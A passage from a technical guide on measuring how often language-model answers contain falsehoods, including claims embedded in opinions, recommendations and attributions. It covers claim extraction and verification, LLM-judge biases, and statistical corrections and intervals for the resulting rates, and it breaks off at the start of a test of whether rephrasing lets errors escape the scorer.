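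*If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) adds a step that rewrites such questions. A language model first generates questions from the claim and the evidence. A second prompt breaks each question into simpler ones, such as whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so whether any Bollywood film won it, and if so which one. Finally, a reasoning model reads the claim, the evidence and the questions and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

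The researchers report gains of 2–5% over a reasoning model that gets no questions. Much of that gain comes from having questions at all, so comparing the rewritten questions with the originals is a fairer test of the rewriting step. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) across three versions of the final prompt. BioNLI contains biomedical claims, and WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia.

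| Model | BioNLI, 5,073 claims | BioNLI, sample of 300 | WiCE, 358 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Not tested | +1.3 to +3.5 | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 to +1.0 | +0.8 to +0.9 | −1.8 to +0.5 |

On WiCE, rewriting lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons. It also did not improve results on FEVER, whose simple claims average eight words. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suggest that the method helps most with complicated claims and capable models. The results are consistent with that, but most of the differences are small.

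The rewriting was also incomplete. The researchers did not check by hand whether the new questions were free of presuppositions, and in their printed examples, the original questions remain on the list with the new ones. For one biomedical claim, the number of questions rose from 5 to 20. The model then skipped several of them and wrongly rejected the claim.

The verifier should search for whether an embedded claim is true before it searches for details. To check "Antibiotics shorten a cold by three days", it should search for "Do antibiotics shorten a cold?" rather than "Why do antibiotics shorten a cold by three days?" The second search is more likely to find pages that repeat the mistake.

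### Matching evidence to each claim

A verifier may need the conversation to check one claim in a sentence and medical sources to check another. If it receives the same documents for every claim, it will often have the wrong ones.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news events into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each smaller claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true, with different kinds of help.

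| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.549 |
| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.596 |
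| Smaller claims with Qwen's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

The last two results come from a smaller test set, so only large differences from the other rows are meaningful. The drop to 0.434 is large enough to show that splitting the rumour did more harm than good when Qwen had to rely on its own verdicts and the evidence wasn't sorted by claim. Even with human verdicts, repeating all the evidence brought only a small gain, which could be due to chance.

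Akhter and colleagues also compared Qwen's verdicts on the smaller claims with those of a much smaller graph neural network trained for the task. Qwen labelled 24% of the claims false, although only about 9% were, and just 28% of its "false" labels were correct. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm. The graph neural network left 35% of the claims undecided, compared with 16% for Qwen.

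The smaller model was worse at labelling individual claims. Yet when its verdicts replaced Qwen's in the final step, with matching evidence, the F1 score for whole rumours was almost the same (0.584 and 0.596). Akhter and colleagues conclude that leaving a claim undecided does less damage than getting it wrong. The smaller model's results varied widely between runs, so this is only moderate evidence. Its caution also meant that it caught only 4% of the false claims, while Qwen caught 31%. An evaluator should therefore allow "undecided" as a verdict, but should also report how often the verifier uses it and how many known falsehoods it leaves undecided.

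Evidence that matches a claim can still be too weak to support it. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes verifiers that accepted outdated or ambiguous evidence, and others that passed a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a verifier could pass "Penicillin, which kills cold viruses, is cheap" because a price list supports the part about price. The extractor should split the sentence so that the claim about viruses gets its own verdict.

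### How the frame affects the verifier

The wording around a claim can also change the verdict, even when the verifier has the right evidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests for this. One part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer. The researchers had GPT-4o add either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", or an expression of confidence to each answer, and people corrected the results. Five language models then judged whether the answers were correct. They could see the reference answers, so the hedges should not have affected their verdicts.

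Most of the judges were harsher on hedged answers. The table shows how often they accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Original wording | With confidence | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

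GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Hedging barely affected human judges, whose accuracy in a test with 100 answers was 87.3% with the original wording and 87.0% with hedges.

A verifier with GPT-4o's bias would reject more hedged answers, including those that were wrong, so the bias doesn't help a model hide errors. But it penalises a model for hedging correct claims. For example, the verifier could mark "I'm not sure, but a cold usually lasts seven to ten days" as false, but would accept the same claim without the hedge.

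These judges are now old. The nearest later test is part of a benchmark in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), but its judges chose the better of two answers instead of checking one against a reference, so it isn't a replication. The researchers made the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive, then counted how many correct choices the judges reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 35.3% of its correct choices, o4-mini 10.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%. Prometheus-7B, a model trained as a judge, reversed 68.4%. This suggests that stronger general-purpose models are less sensitive to tone. Because both answers changed at once, the figures don't show whether the judges penalized hedging, rewarded confidence or did both.

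More recent judges still react to other kinds of wording. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reports tests of five language models from that year as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The order of two answers and a statement that most people preferred one of them hardly affected the judges' choices. Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer changed many verdicts. The citations made judges less likely to choose an answer, which may be reasonable, since some of the sources were implausible. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. The study did not test hedging, so it remains unknown how current models would do on EMBER.

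Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These models cost far less to run, so they may appeal to someone with thousands of claims to check, but they were more biased than the 2026 language models. Putting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

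A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal such a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert to those labelled as coming from an ordinary person, a language model or an unknown source, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the label. The words "experts have shown" in front of a claim could influence a verifier in the same way.

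### Separate verdicts on content and endorsement

The verifier should receive the claim without its frame, so it checks "Antibiotics shorten a cold" rather than "Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold" or "I think it's a shame that so few doctors realise antibiotics shorten a cold." A separate step reads the whole answer, including the frame, and decides whether the answer endorses the claim, leaves it open or rejects it. This step should be done without the verifier's verdict, because knowing that a claim is false could make the answer seem more doubtful about it than it is.

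The claim should keep any "may" or "probably" that belongs to it. Checking whether a source made the claim is a separate step, for which the verifier also needs the attribution.

Suppose a user uploads a leaflet and the model replies, "Your leaflet says that antibiotics shorten a cold, so ask your doctor for some." Because the leaflet does say this, a verifier that received the whole sentence could mark everything as supported. With separate steps, the verifier should find that "Antibiotics shorten a cold" is contradicted. The other step should find that the answer endorses this claim, because the advice depends on it, and the answer therefore contains one falsehood.

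The table shows what happens if either step goes wrong.

| Verdict on "Antibiotics shorten a cold" | Verdict on endorsement | Falsehoods counted |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Endorses | One, correctly |
| Supported (wrong) | Endorses | None |
| Undecided (wrong) | Endorses | None; the claim is recorded as undecided |
| Contradicted | Leaves open (wrong) | None; the claim is recorded as a falsehood passed on |
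| Contradicted | Rejects (wrong) | None; the answer gets credit for a correction |
| Supported (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) | One, for rejecting a claim that the verifier thinks is true |

In the last row, the scorer makes two mistakes that cancel out. It treats the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold as true, and it records the model as denying the claim when the model endorsed it. The scorer still counts one falsehood, which is the correct number, so an evaluator who compared only the final counts with human labels would miss both errors. Each step therefore needs its own test, with human labels for whether the claim is true and separate labels for whether the answer endorses it.

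## Computing a falsehood rate that includes embedded content

After the verifier has judged each proposition, the evaluator turns the verdicts into a rate. That rate depends on the unit being counted, how the evaluator counts overlapping claims, and errors in extraction and verification.

### Three rates

Suppose the evaluator scores $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has $w_i$ words and $n_i$ scored propositions, of which $f_i$ are false. A proposition is scored if the answer presents it as true and the verifier has checked it. Propositions the verifier could not decide count in $n_i$ but not in $f_i$, so the evaluator should also report their number.

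$$R_{\text{claims}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad R_{\text{answers}} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } f_i \geq 1}{N}, \qquad R_{\text{words}} = 1000 \times \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The first rate is the share of propositions that are false, the second is the share of answers with at least one falsehood, and the third is the number of falsehoods per thousand words. Adding an opinion to an answer affects the three rates differently. The table assumes that none of the rates starts at 0% or 100%.

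| Sentence added | Share of propositions | Share of answers | Per thousand words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure opinion | No change | No change | Falls |
| Opinion with a true embedded claim | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Opinion with a false embedded claim | Rises | Rises if the answer had no falsehood before | Rises |
| Opinion with a false embedded claim, when the scorer skips opinions | No change | No change | Falls |

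Removing the sentence has the opposite effect. The last row shows a good reason not to use falsehoods per thousand words with a scorer that skips opinions: each false opinion makes the model look more accurate.

The share of answers with at least one false proposition depends heavily on answer length. If 3.83% of propositions were false and errors occurred independently, 37% of answers with 12 propositions would contain at least one false proposition. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would usually be lower.

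The first two rates can rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, 12.7% of the o3 model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, which helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by adding obvious truths. The GPT-5 reasoning model made 7.2 correct claims per response, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, or about one incorrect claim for every three responses. Only 4.8% of its responses had a major incorrect claim, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

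### Recounting the antibiotics answer

The four-sentence answer about antibiotics conveys six propositions:

- The user's doctor refused antibiotics. (True, if the user said so.)
- Antibiotics clear up a cold quickly. (False.)
- Some experts argue that antibiotics shorten a cold by three days. (True, if a few experts do.)
- Antibiotics shorten a cold by three days. (False.)
- Finishing a course of antibiotics kills the cold virus. (False.)
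- A cold usually lasts seven to ten days. (True.)

The answer is 49 words long. The table shows how the counts change with the evaluator's policy.

| What the evaluator counts | False propositions | Share of propositions | Per thousand words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions only | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Embedded claims, with sentence 2 only as a report of what experts say | 2 of 5 | 40% | 41 |
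| Embedded claims, with the content of sentence 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 61 |
| Embedded claims, with what sentence 2 suggests about expert opinion | 3 of 6 | 50% | 61 |
| All six propositions, after merging the two false claims about recovery time | 2 of 5 | 40% | 41 |
| All six propositions, after merging all three false claims | 1 of 4 | 25% | 20 |

The third row gives the right count here because the answer as a whole endorses the experts' argument in sentence 2. The second and fourth rows show what a scorer would report if it read sentence 2 alone and applied one of the other attribution policies. The answer counts as containing a falsehood in every row except the first.

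The proposition that the doctor refused is true, but the user supplied it. Leaving it out would raise the rate from 50% (3 of 6) to 60% (3 of 5). An evaluator should state whether facts repeated from the question count, since a model could otherwise lower its rate by restating what users tell it.

A simple rule for overlapping claims is to merge two only if each implies the other. "Antibiotics clear up a cold quickly" and "Antibiotics shorten a cold by three days" count separately, because a trial that found a one-day benefit would refute the second but leave the first open to dispute. The claim that antibiotics kill the virus is also separate, because it concerns how antibiotics work.

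All three errors probably come from one misconception, but merging them would require the evaluator to guess the misconception behind each error. The share of answers with at least one false claim already avoids counting one misconception three times, since it counts each answer once however many false claims it contains.

The evaluator should merge exact repeats of a false claim. If an answer states that antibiotics shorten a cold and later calls it a shame that doctors forget this, it conveys the same falsehood twice. The evaluator should count it once, as a plain claim, so that the embedded total contains only falsehoods that a scorer checking only plain claims would miss.

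Extractors can also create repeated claims when they add context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their extractor can attach "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, which turns three pieces of information into four. The same can happen with a false presupposition. An extractor might split "The new antibiotic for colds is cheap and safe" into one claim about price and another about safety, both of which assume that the drug exists. It should list the drug's existence once, as a separate claim.

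### What embedded claims do to a larger total

Suppose 1,000 answers contain 10,000 plain claims, of which 3% are false, and 2,000 embedded propositions, of which 8% are false. These numbers are invented. A scorer that ignores embedded content reports 300 out of 10,000, or 3.0%. With embedded content, the rate is

$$\frac{300 + 160}{10{,}000 + 2{,}000} = 3.83\%.$$

The embedded propositions are false more than twice as often as the plain claims, but they make up only a sixth of everything scored, so including them raises the overall falsehood rate by less than one percentage point. A reader who saw only the overall rate could easily miss how much higher the rate is for embedded propositions.

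If the extractor finds only half the embedded propositions and is equally likely to find true and false ones, the rate is 380 out of 11,000, or 3.45%. A scorer whose method includes embedded content can therefore still report a rate close to the one computed without it.

### Correcting for extractor errors

An evaluator who knows how often the extractor errs can correct for it, one frame at a time. For frame $k$, let $E_k$ be the number of propositions the extractor returns. Its precision $\pi_k$ is the share of these that the answers really convey, and its recall $\rho_k$ is the share of the propositions in that frame that it finds. If $r_k$ is the share of false propositions among the genuine ones it returns, then

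$$\hat N_k = \frac{\pi_k E_k}{\rho_k}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{\sum_k \hat N_k\, r_k}{\sum_k \hat N_k}.$$

$\hat N_k$ is the estimated number of propositions in the frame, and $\hat R$ is the corrected falsehood rate. Suppose the extractor returns 1,250 embedded propositions, of which 1,000 are genuine and 250 are claims that the answers never made. The verifier marks 80 of the genuine ones and 100 of the spurious ones as false. For now, assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the extractor handles plain claims perfectly.

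| Stage | False propositions | Scored propositions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 480 | 11,250 | 4.27% |
| After removing spurious claims | 380 | 11,000 | 3.45% |
| After also correcting for recall of 0.5 | 460 | 12,000 | 3.83% |

The uncorrected rate is too high even though the extractor missed half the embedded propositions. Spurious claims are often exaggerated versions of an answer's actual claims, so they may well be false more often than genuine ones.

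The evaluator doesn't have to inspect all 1,250 claims. If $o_k$ is the share of all returned propositions that the verifier marks false, and $s_k$ is the same share among spurious ones in a hand-checked sample, then

$$r_k = \frac{o_k - (1-\pi_k)\,s_k}{\pi_k}.$$

Here $o_k$ is 180/1,250, or 0.144, $\pi_k$ is 0.8 and $s_k$ is 0.4, which gives the correct 8%.

The recall correction assumes that the extractor misses true and false propositions equally often, and it fails when the rates differ. Suppose the extractor finds only 40 of the 160 false embedded propositions but 960 of the 1,840 true ones. Overall recall is still 0.5, but only 4% of the propositions it finds are false. The correction then estimates 80 false propositions among the 2,000, which gives a total falsehood rate of 3.17% instead of 3.83%.

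An extractor that corrects errors without flagging them loses false claims but no true ones. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such changes can make a text look more accurate than it is. Claimify's prompt is better at recovering facts about named people than general claims about cause and effect, which is the form medical misconceptions often take.

Measuring recall separately for false and true propositions corrects this. In this example, recall is 0.25 for false propositions and about 0.52 for true ones. Dividing 40 by 0.25 recovers the original 160 false propositions, and dividing 960 by 0.52 recovers the roughly 1,840 true ones. It is difficult to find enough false propositions to measure their recall.

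### Correcting for verifier errors

For a falsehood rate, a verifier's *sensitivity* is the share of false propositions that it marks false, and its *specificity* is the share of true propositions that it does not. A false proposition that the verifier leaves undecided therefore lowers its sensitivity. If the true rate is $\theta$, the rate the verifier reports will on average be

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta).$$

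The first term counts falsehoods caught, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers. That paper estimates the share of *correct* answers, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the observed rate, then divides the result by sensitivity minus the false alarm rate.

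Suppose the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Of the 460 false propositions in the invented data, it catches 414. It also marks about 231 of the 11,540 true ones as false, so the observed rate is 5.37%. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.0537 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0337}{0.88} = 3.83\%.$$

When falsehoods are rare, the corrected rate depends mainly on specificity. If the evaluator had estimated specificity at 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.7%. At 0.99, it would be 4.9%, and at 0.94 it would be negative, which is impossible.

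The correction becomes much less stable as the verifier gets worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting any corrected figure. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is only 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash with web search on the cancer presuppositions, where specificity was 0.31 and a true rate of 10% would be measured as about 72%. An evaluator who estimated specificity at 0.29 would correct that 72% to about 3%, while one who estimated it at 0.33 would get 16%. No realistic labelling effort would justify much confidence in either figure.

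Each frame needs its own correction because a verifier may be less reliable on embedded claims than on plain ones. Suppose 8% of embedded claims are false, and the verifier's sensitivity is 0.90 for both kinds of claim, but its specificity is 0.98 for plain claims and 0.90 for embedded ones. It would mark 16.4% of the embedded claims false. Correcting that rate with the figures for plain claims leaves it at 16.4%, while using the figures for embedded claims gives 8%.

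Fiedler found a similar problem when comparing models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, because the judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers. Error rates measured on one model or frame should therefore not be used for another without checking that they match.

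**The share of answers containing a falsehood needs its own correction**, because even a small false alarm rate adds up over a long answer. If a verifier has a specificity of 0.98 and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one proposition in 21.5% of entirely true answers with 12 propositions. The evaluator can use the same formula, but with sensitivity and specificity measured on whole answers.

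The evaluator should first remove the effect of spurious claims, then correct for verifier error, and then adjust for recall. For attributed claims, the endorsement step can also introduce errors. The simplest approach is to measure how often the verdict and endorsement steps together produce the right decision on whether to count a falsehood.

### Estimating the error rates from a labelled sample

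One sample of human labels can supply all these figures:

1. Draw whole answers at random, for example 100 of the 1,000.
2. Have at least two annotators read each answer and list its propositions by frame before they see the extractor's list.
3. Compare the lists. Recall is the share of the annotators' propositions that the extractor found, and precision is the share of the extractor's propositions that the annotators accept.
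4. Have the annotators check each proposition against evidence without seeing the verifier's verdict, then compare the two sets of verdicts.

Precision is the easiest to measure, because annotators only need to compare each extracted claim with the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 more made no sense without context. The answers were biographies and texts about science and geography, so the result is weak evidence of precision on opinions and advice.

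Recall on false embedded propositions is the hardest to estimate. A sample of 100 answers should contain about 200 embedded propositions, of which only 16 are false. If the extractor finds 4 of those 16, its estimated recall is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 49%. It found 40 false embedded propositions in the full set, so the actual total could then be anywhere from about 80 to 390.

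That calculation uses the Wilson interval, one of the methods Anglin (2026) found reliable in small samples in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The standard textbook interval is often too narrow when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 cases, the standard interval runs from 0.76 to almost 1.00, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96.

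To find more false propositions, an evaluator can add answers to questions that tend to produce errors. These extra answers help estimate recall and sensitivity, but they can't show how often falsehoods occur. They help only if the extractor and verifier behave the same way on them as on ordinary answers.

**Uncertainty in the corrected rate.** Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the uncertainty from the full set with that from the labelled sample. Written for a falsehood rate, with $a$ for sensitivity, $b$ for specificity, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ for the numbers of false and true propositions in the sample, it is

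$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_T} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_F}}{(a+b-1)^2}.$$

The running example has 12,000 scored propositions, and its 100 labelled answers contain 46 false propositions and 1,154 true ones. The 95% interval around the 3.83% estimate is roughly 2.8% to 4.9%, even before allowing for correlation between propositions in the same answer. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten true and ten false propositions, then choosing the rest of the sample according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. For a rare kind of falsehood, this usually means labelling many more true propositions than false ones.

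**An alternative correction.** Another method starts from the human labels. It takes the falsehood rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the verifier's rates in the full set and in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

If people find 4.0% of the sampled propositions false, and the verifier marks 5.6% of the sample and 5.37% of the full set as false, then the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is 3.77%. The evaluator normally chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, which keeps the estimate close to the rate people found in the sample when the verifier is poor.

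This method, called prediction-powered inference, performed best in Fiedler's tests, although it also gave distorted results when the judge was very poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, which Fiedler cites, found it more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the full set. It therefore suits a labelled sample drawn at random from the answers being scored, but not one with extra falsehoods added.

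### Why intervals should resample whole answers

Propositions in the same answer are related. If a model has wrongly learned that antibiotics treat colds, it may produce three false claims in one answer and none in the next fifty. A formula that treats all 12,000 propositions as independent will therefore make the rate look more certain than it is.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that grouping test questions makes no difference if the results within a group are unrelated, but at the other extreme, a group whose results always agree counts as one observation. Ignoring verifier error, the 95% interval for the true-rate example in the invented data is 3.5% to 4.2% if the propositions are treated as independent. With 12 propositions per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the interval is 45% wider, about 3.3% to 4.3%.

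The evaluator can allow for this without knowing the correlation by using a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the original 1,000 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep every proposition in each answer drawn.
2. Resample the labelled answers in the same way, and recalculate the extractor's and verifier's error rates for each frame.
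3. Calculate the corrected falsehood rate.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the evaluation includes several answers to each question, the evaluator should resample questions instead, because those answers are related too.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a worked example of most of this procedure. To estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled 82 whole papers, drew new values for the two error rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. They drew the error rates as though the labelled pairs were independent. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by resampling labelled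 answers.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models by their research proposals, drew six comparisons from each set of related literature. Resampling whole sets widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

A bootstrap can still fail in small samples. If the verifier catches all 16 false embedded propositions, every resample will also show perfect sensitivity. Anglin deals with this by adding a few artificial successes and failures before resampling. In a simulation, Anglin also got more accurate intervals by resampling people and then texts within each person, when each person had written a moderate number of texts. With only a few texts per person, those intervals were too wide.

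### How much scores depend on the way claims are split

A claim-level rate depends on how many claims the extractor draws from a text. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested seven ways of splitting 6,000 biographies written by 12 language models into claims. The average share of claims that Wikipedia supported ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method.

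Most of that range comes from one method based on grammatical parsing, which often misstated its source. Without it, the range is only 33.0% to 35.3%, although the average number of claims per biography still varies from about 20 to 44. Finer splitting therefore had a modest effect on average, at least for biographies.

The choice of claim-extraction method mattered more for comparisons between similar models. Five of the seven methods scored the smaller version of the Vicuna model higher than the larger one, and two did the reverse. After Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the source sentence didn't support, all seven scored the larger version higher. Before comparing models, an evaluator should check embedded claims in the same way, but against the whole answer, since one sentence may not show what an answer endorses.

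The context added to each claim can have a larger effect. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) varied how they split the same biographies into claims, how they added context and whether the verifier saw that context. The average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" failed on its own but passed once the claim named Susan Sarandon. Removing repeated claims cut the average number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0 for the basic method, but it changed the score by less than 2.5 points in eight of the nine combinations tested. The score changed by 3.7 points in the ninth, where the extractor had repeated the same context in many claims.

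These studies used old models, but the problem persists. In *TriQua*, three methods run on the same Qwen model from 2026 split 200 answers into 5,198, 10,686 and 10,032 claims. The third method's count rises to 15,216 if the evaluator counts details such as dates separately. Liu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones on a set of biographies. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points when they scored these smaller units and merged repeats, 8.5 without merging, and 9.2 when they scored whole claims. However, the human scores were based on very small facts, which probably favoured the smaller units.

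Splitting a claim into more parts can make checking more accurate, but it also introduces errors, as Hu, Long and Wang (2025) describe in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In *TriQua*, checking short claims whole gave better overall results than splitting them, partly because one wrongly rejected part was enough to reject the entire claim.

For embedded content, the main precaution is to split content into propositions equally finely in every frame. If the extractor split each embedded proposition in the invented data into two with the same verdict, the total falsehood rate would rise from 3.83% to 4.43%, although the answers had not changed. The rate for embedded propositions would still be 8%.

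### Weighting claims by importance

An unweighted rate treats the reason for taking a medicine as no more important than the colour of its box. With a weight $v_j$ for each proposition $j$, and $x_j$ equal to 1 if it is false and 0 otherwise, the evaluator can calculate

$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_j v_j x_j}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary scores detect errors in important claims. They had GPT-4o change the most important fact in its answers, such as the number of planets in the solar system. For questions with a single answer, the share of supported claims fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Among only the claims that GPT-4o considered vital to answering the question, the share fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

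The share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim rose from 45.0% to 89.5%, so this measure was the most sensitive to the changes. However, it also flagged nearly half the unaltered answers, some of which may have been correct but hard to support from the documents provided.

In the antibiotics answer, the three false claims bear directly on whether the user should take antibiotics. Weighting each of them at 3 and each of the other three propositions at 1 raises the rate from 50% to 75%. The 3 is arbitrary, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where such weights should come from.

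The labelling model is supposed to give background information a low importance weight. An embedded presupposition is worded as background, so the model could give little weight to "how quickly they clear up a cold", even though the whole complaint about the doctor depends on it. The labelling model should see the proposition without its frame, together with the user's question. The evaluator should also publish the unweighted rate, so readers can see how much the weights change it.

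### What to report

The most useful format is a separate falsehood rate for each frame, alongside the total. Each rate also needs bounds showing how much it depends on disputed readings.

The table below shows invented data, all labelled by three annotators, who agree on the plain claims but disagree about whether the answers convey some of the embedded propositions. The main rate includes a proposition if at least two annotators find it. The lower bound leaves out every disputed false proposition and includes every disputed true one, while the upper bound does the opposite.

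| Frame | False, all annotators agree | False, disputed | Main rate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 300 of 10,000 | None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Opinion | 50 of 800 | 26 of 200 | 7.0% | 5.1–9.2% |
| Recommendation | 35 of 395 | 50 of 410 | 10.0% | 4.6–19.1% |
| Attribution | 25 of 405 | 24 of 190 | 7.4% | 4.4–11.4% |
| All embedded | 110 of 1,600 | 100 of 800 | 8.0% | 4.8–12.4% |
| Total | 410 of 11,600 | 100 of 800 | 3.83% | 3.3–4.4% |

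The total seems fairly certain, but the rate for recommendations could range from under 5% to 19%, depending on which premises the evaluator accepts. Scoring more answers would narrow the confidence intervals, but only more agreement among annotators would narrow this range. Disputes about whether a proposition is false also call for lower and upper bounds.

The evaluator should also publish:

- the share of answers with a falsehood, the number per thousand words, and the average numbers of propositions and words per answer
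- raw and corrected rates, with the method of correction
- the extractor's precision and recall and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity for each frame, with the size of the labelled sample
- confidence intervals, with a note of whether they include uncertainty in the error rates
- the extraction prompt, the attribution policy and the rule for merging claims
- separate counts of undecided propositions, falsehoods passed on without endorsement, and false premises in questions that the answers left uncorrected

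If the labelled sample is too small to correct the rate for one frame, the evaluator should publish that frame's raw count and leave the frame out of the corrected total. For example, a total labelled as covering only plain assertions and opinions is more useful than one that includes a guess about recommendations.

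## Testing whether rephrasing lets errors escape the scorer

A scorer designed to count embedded falsehoods may still miss many of them. An evaluator can test for this by wording the same falsehood in several ways and checking whether the scorer counts it each time.

### Building the test

1. Collect falsehoods that the evidence clearly contradicts. Match each with a truth that differs from it as little as possible, such as "Antibiotics kill viruses" and "Antibiotics kill bacteria".
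2. Word every falsehood and every truth in each of the five frames below.
3. Run the whole scorer on each version and record whether it counts the target claim as false.

| Frame | Falsehood | Matched truth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "Antibiotics kill viruses." | "Antibiotics kill bacteria." |
| "I think" | "I think antibiotics kill viruses." | "I think antibiotics kill bacteria." |
| Evaluation | "It's wonderful that antibiotics kill viruses." | "It's wonderful that antibiotics kill bacteria." |
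| Recommendation | "Ask for antibiotics, because they kill viruses." | "Ask for antibiotics, because they kill bacteria." |
| Attribution | "Some experts argue that antibiotics kill viruses. That's why I'd ask for some." | "Some experts argue that antibiotics kill bacteria. That's why I'd ask for some." |

The second sentence of the attribution endorses the claim, so the right verdict doesn't depend on the evaluator's policy for open claims. The evaluator can test the shorter version separately.

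For each frame $k$, the results give two rates:

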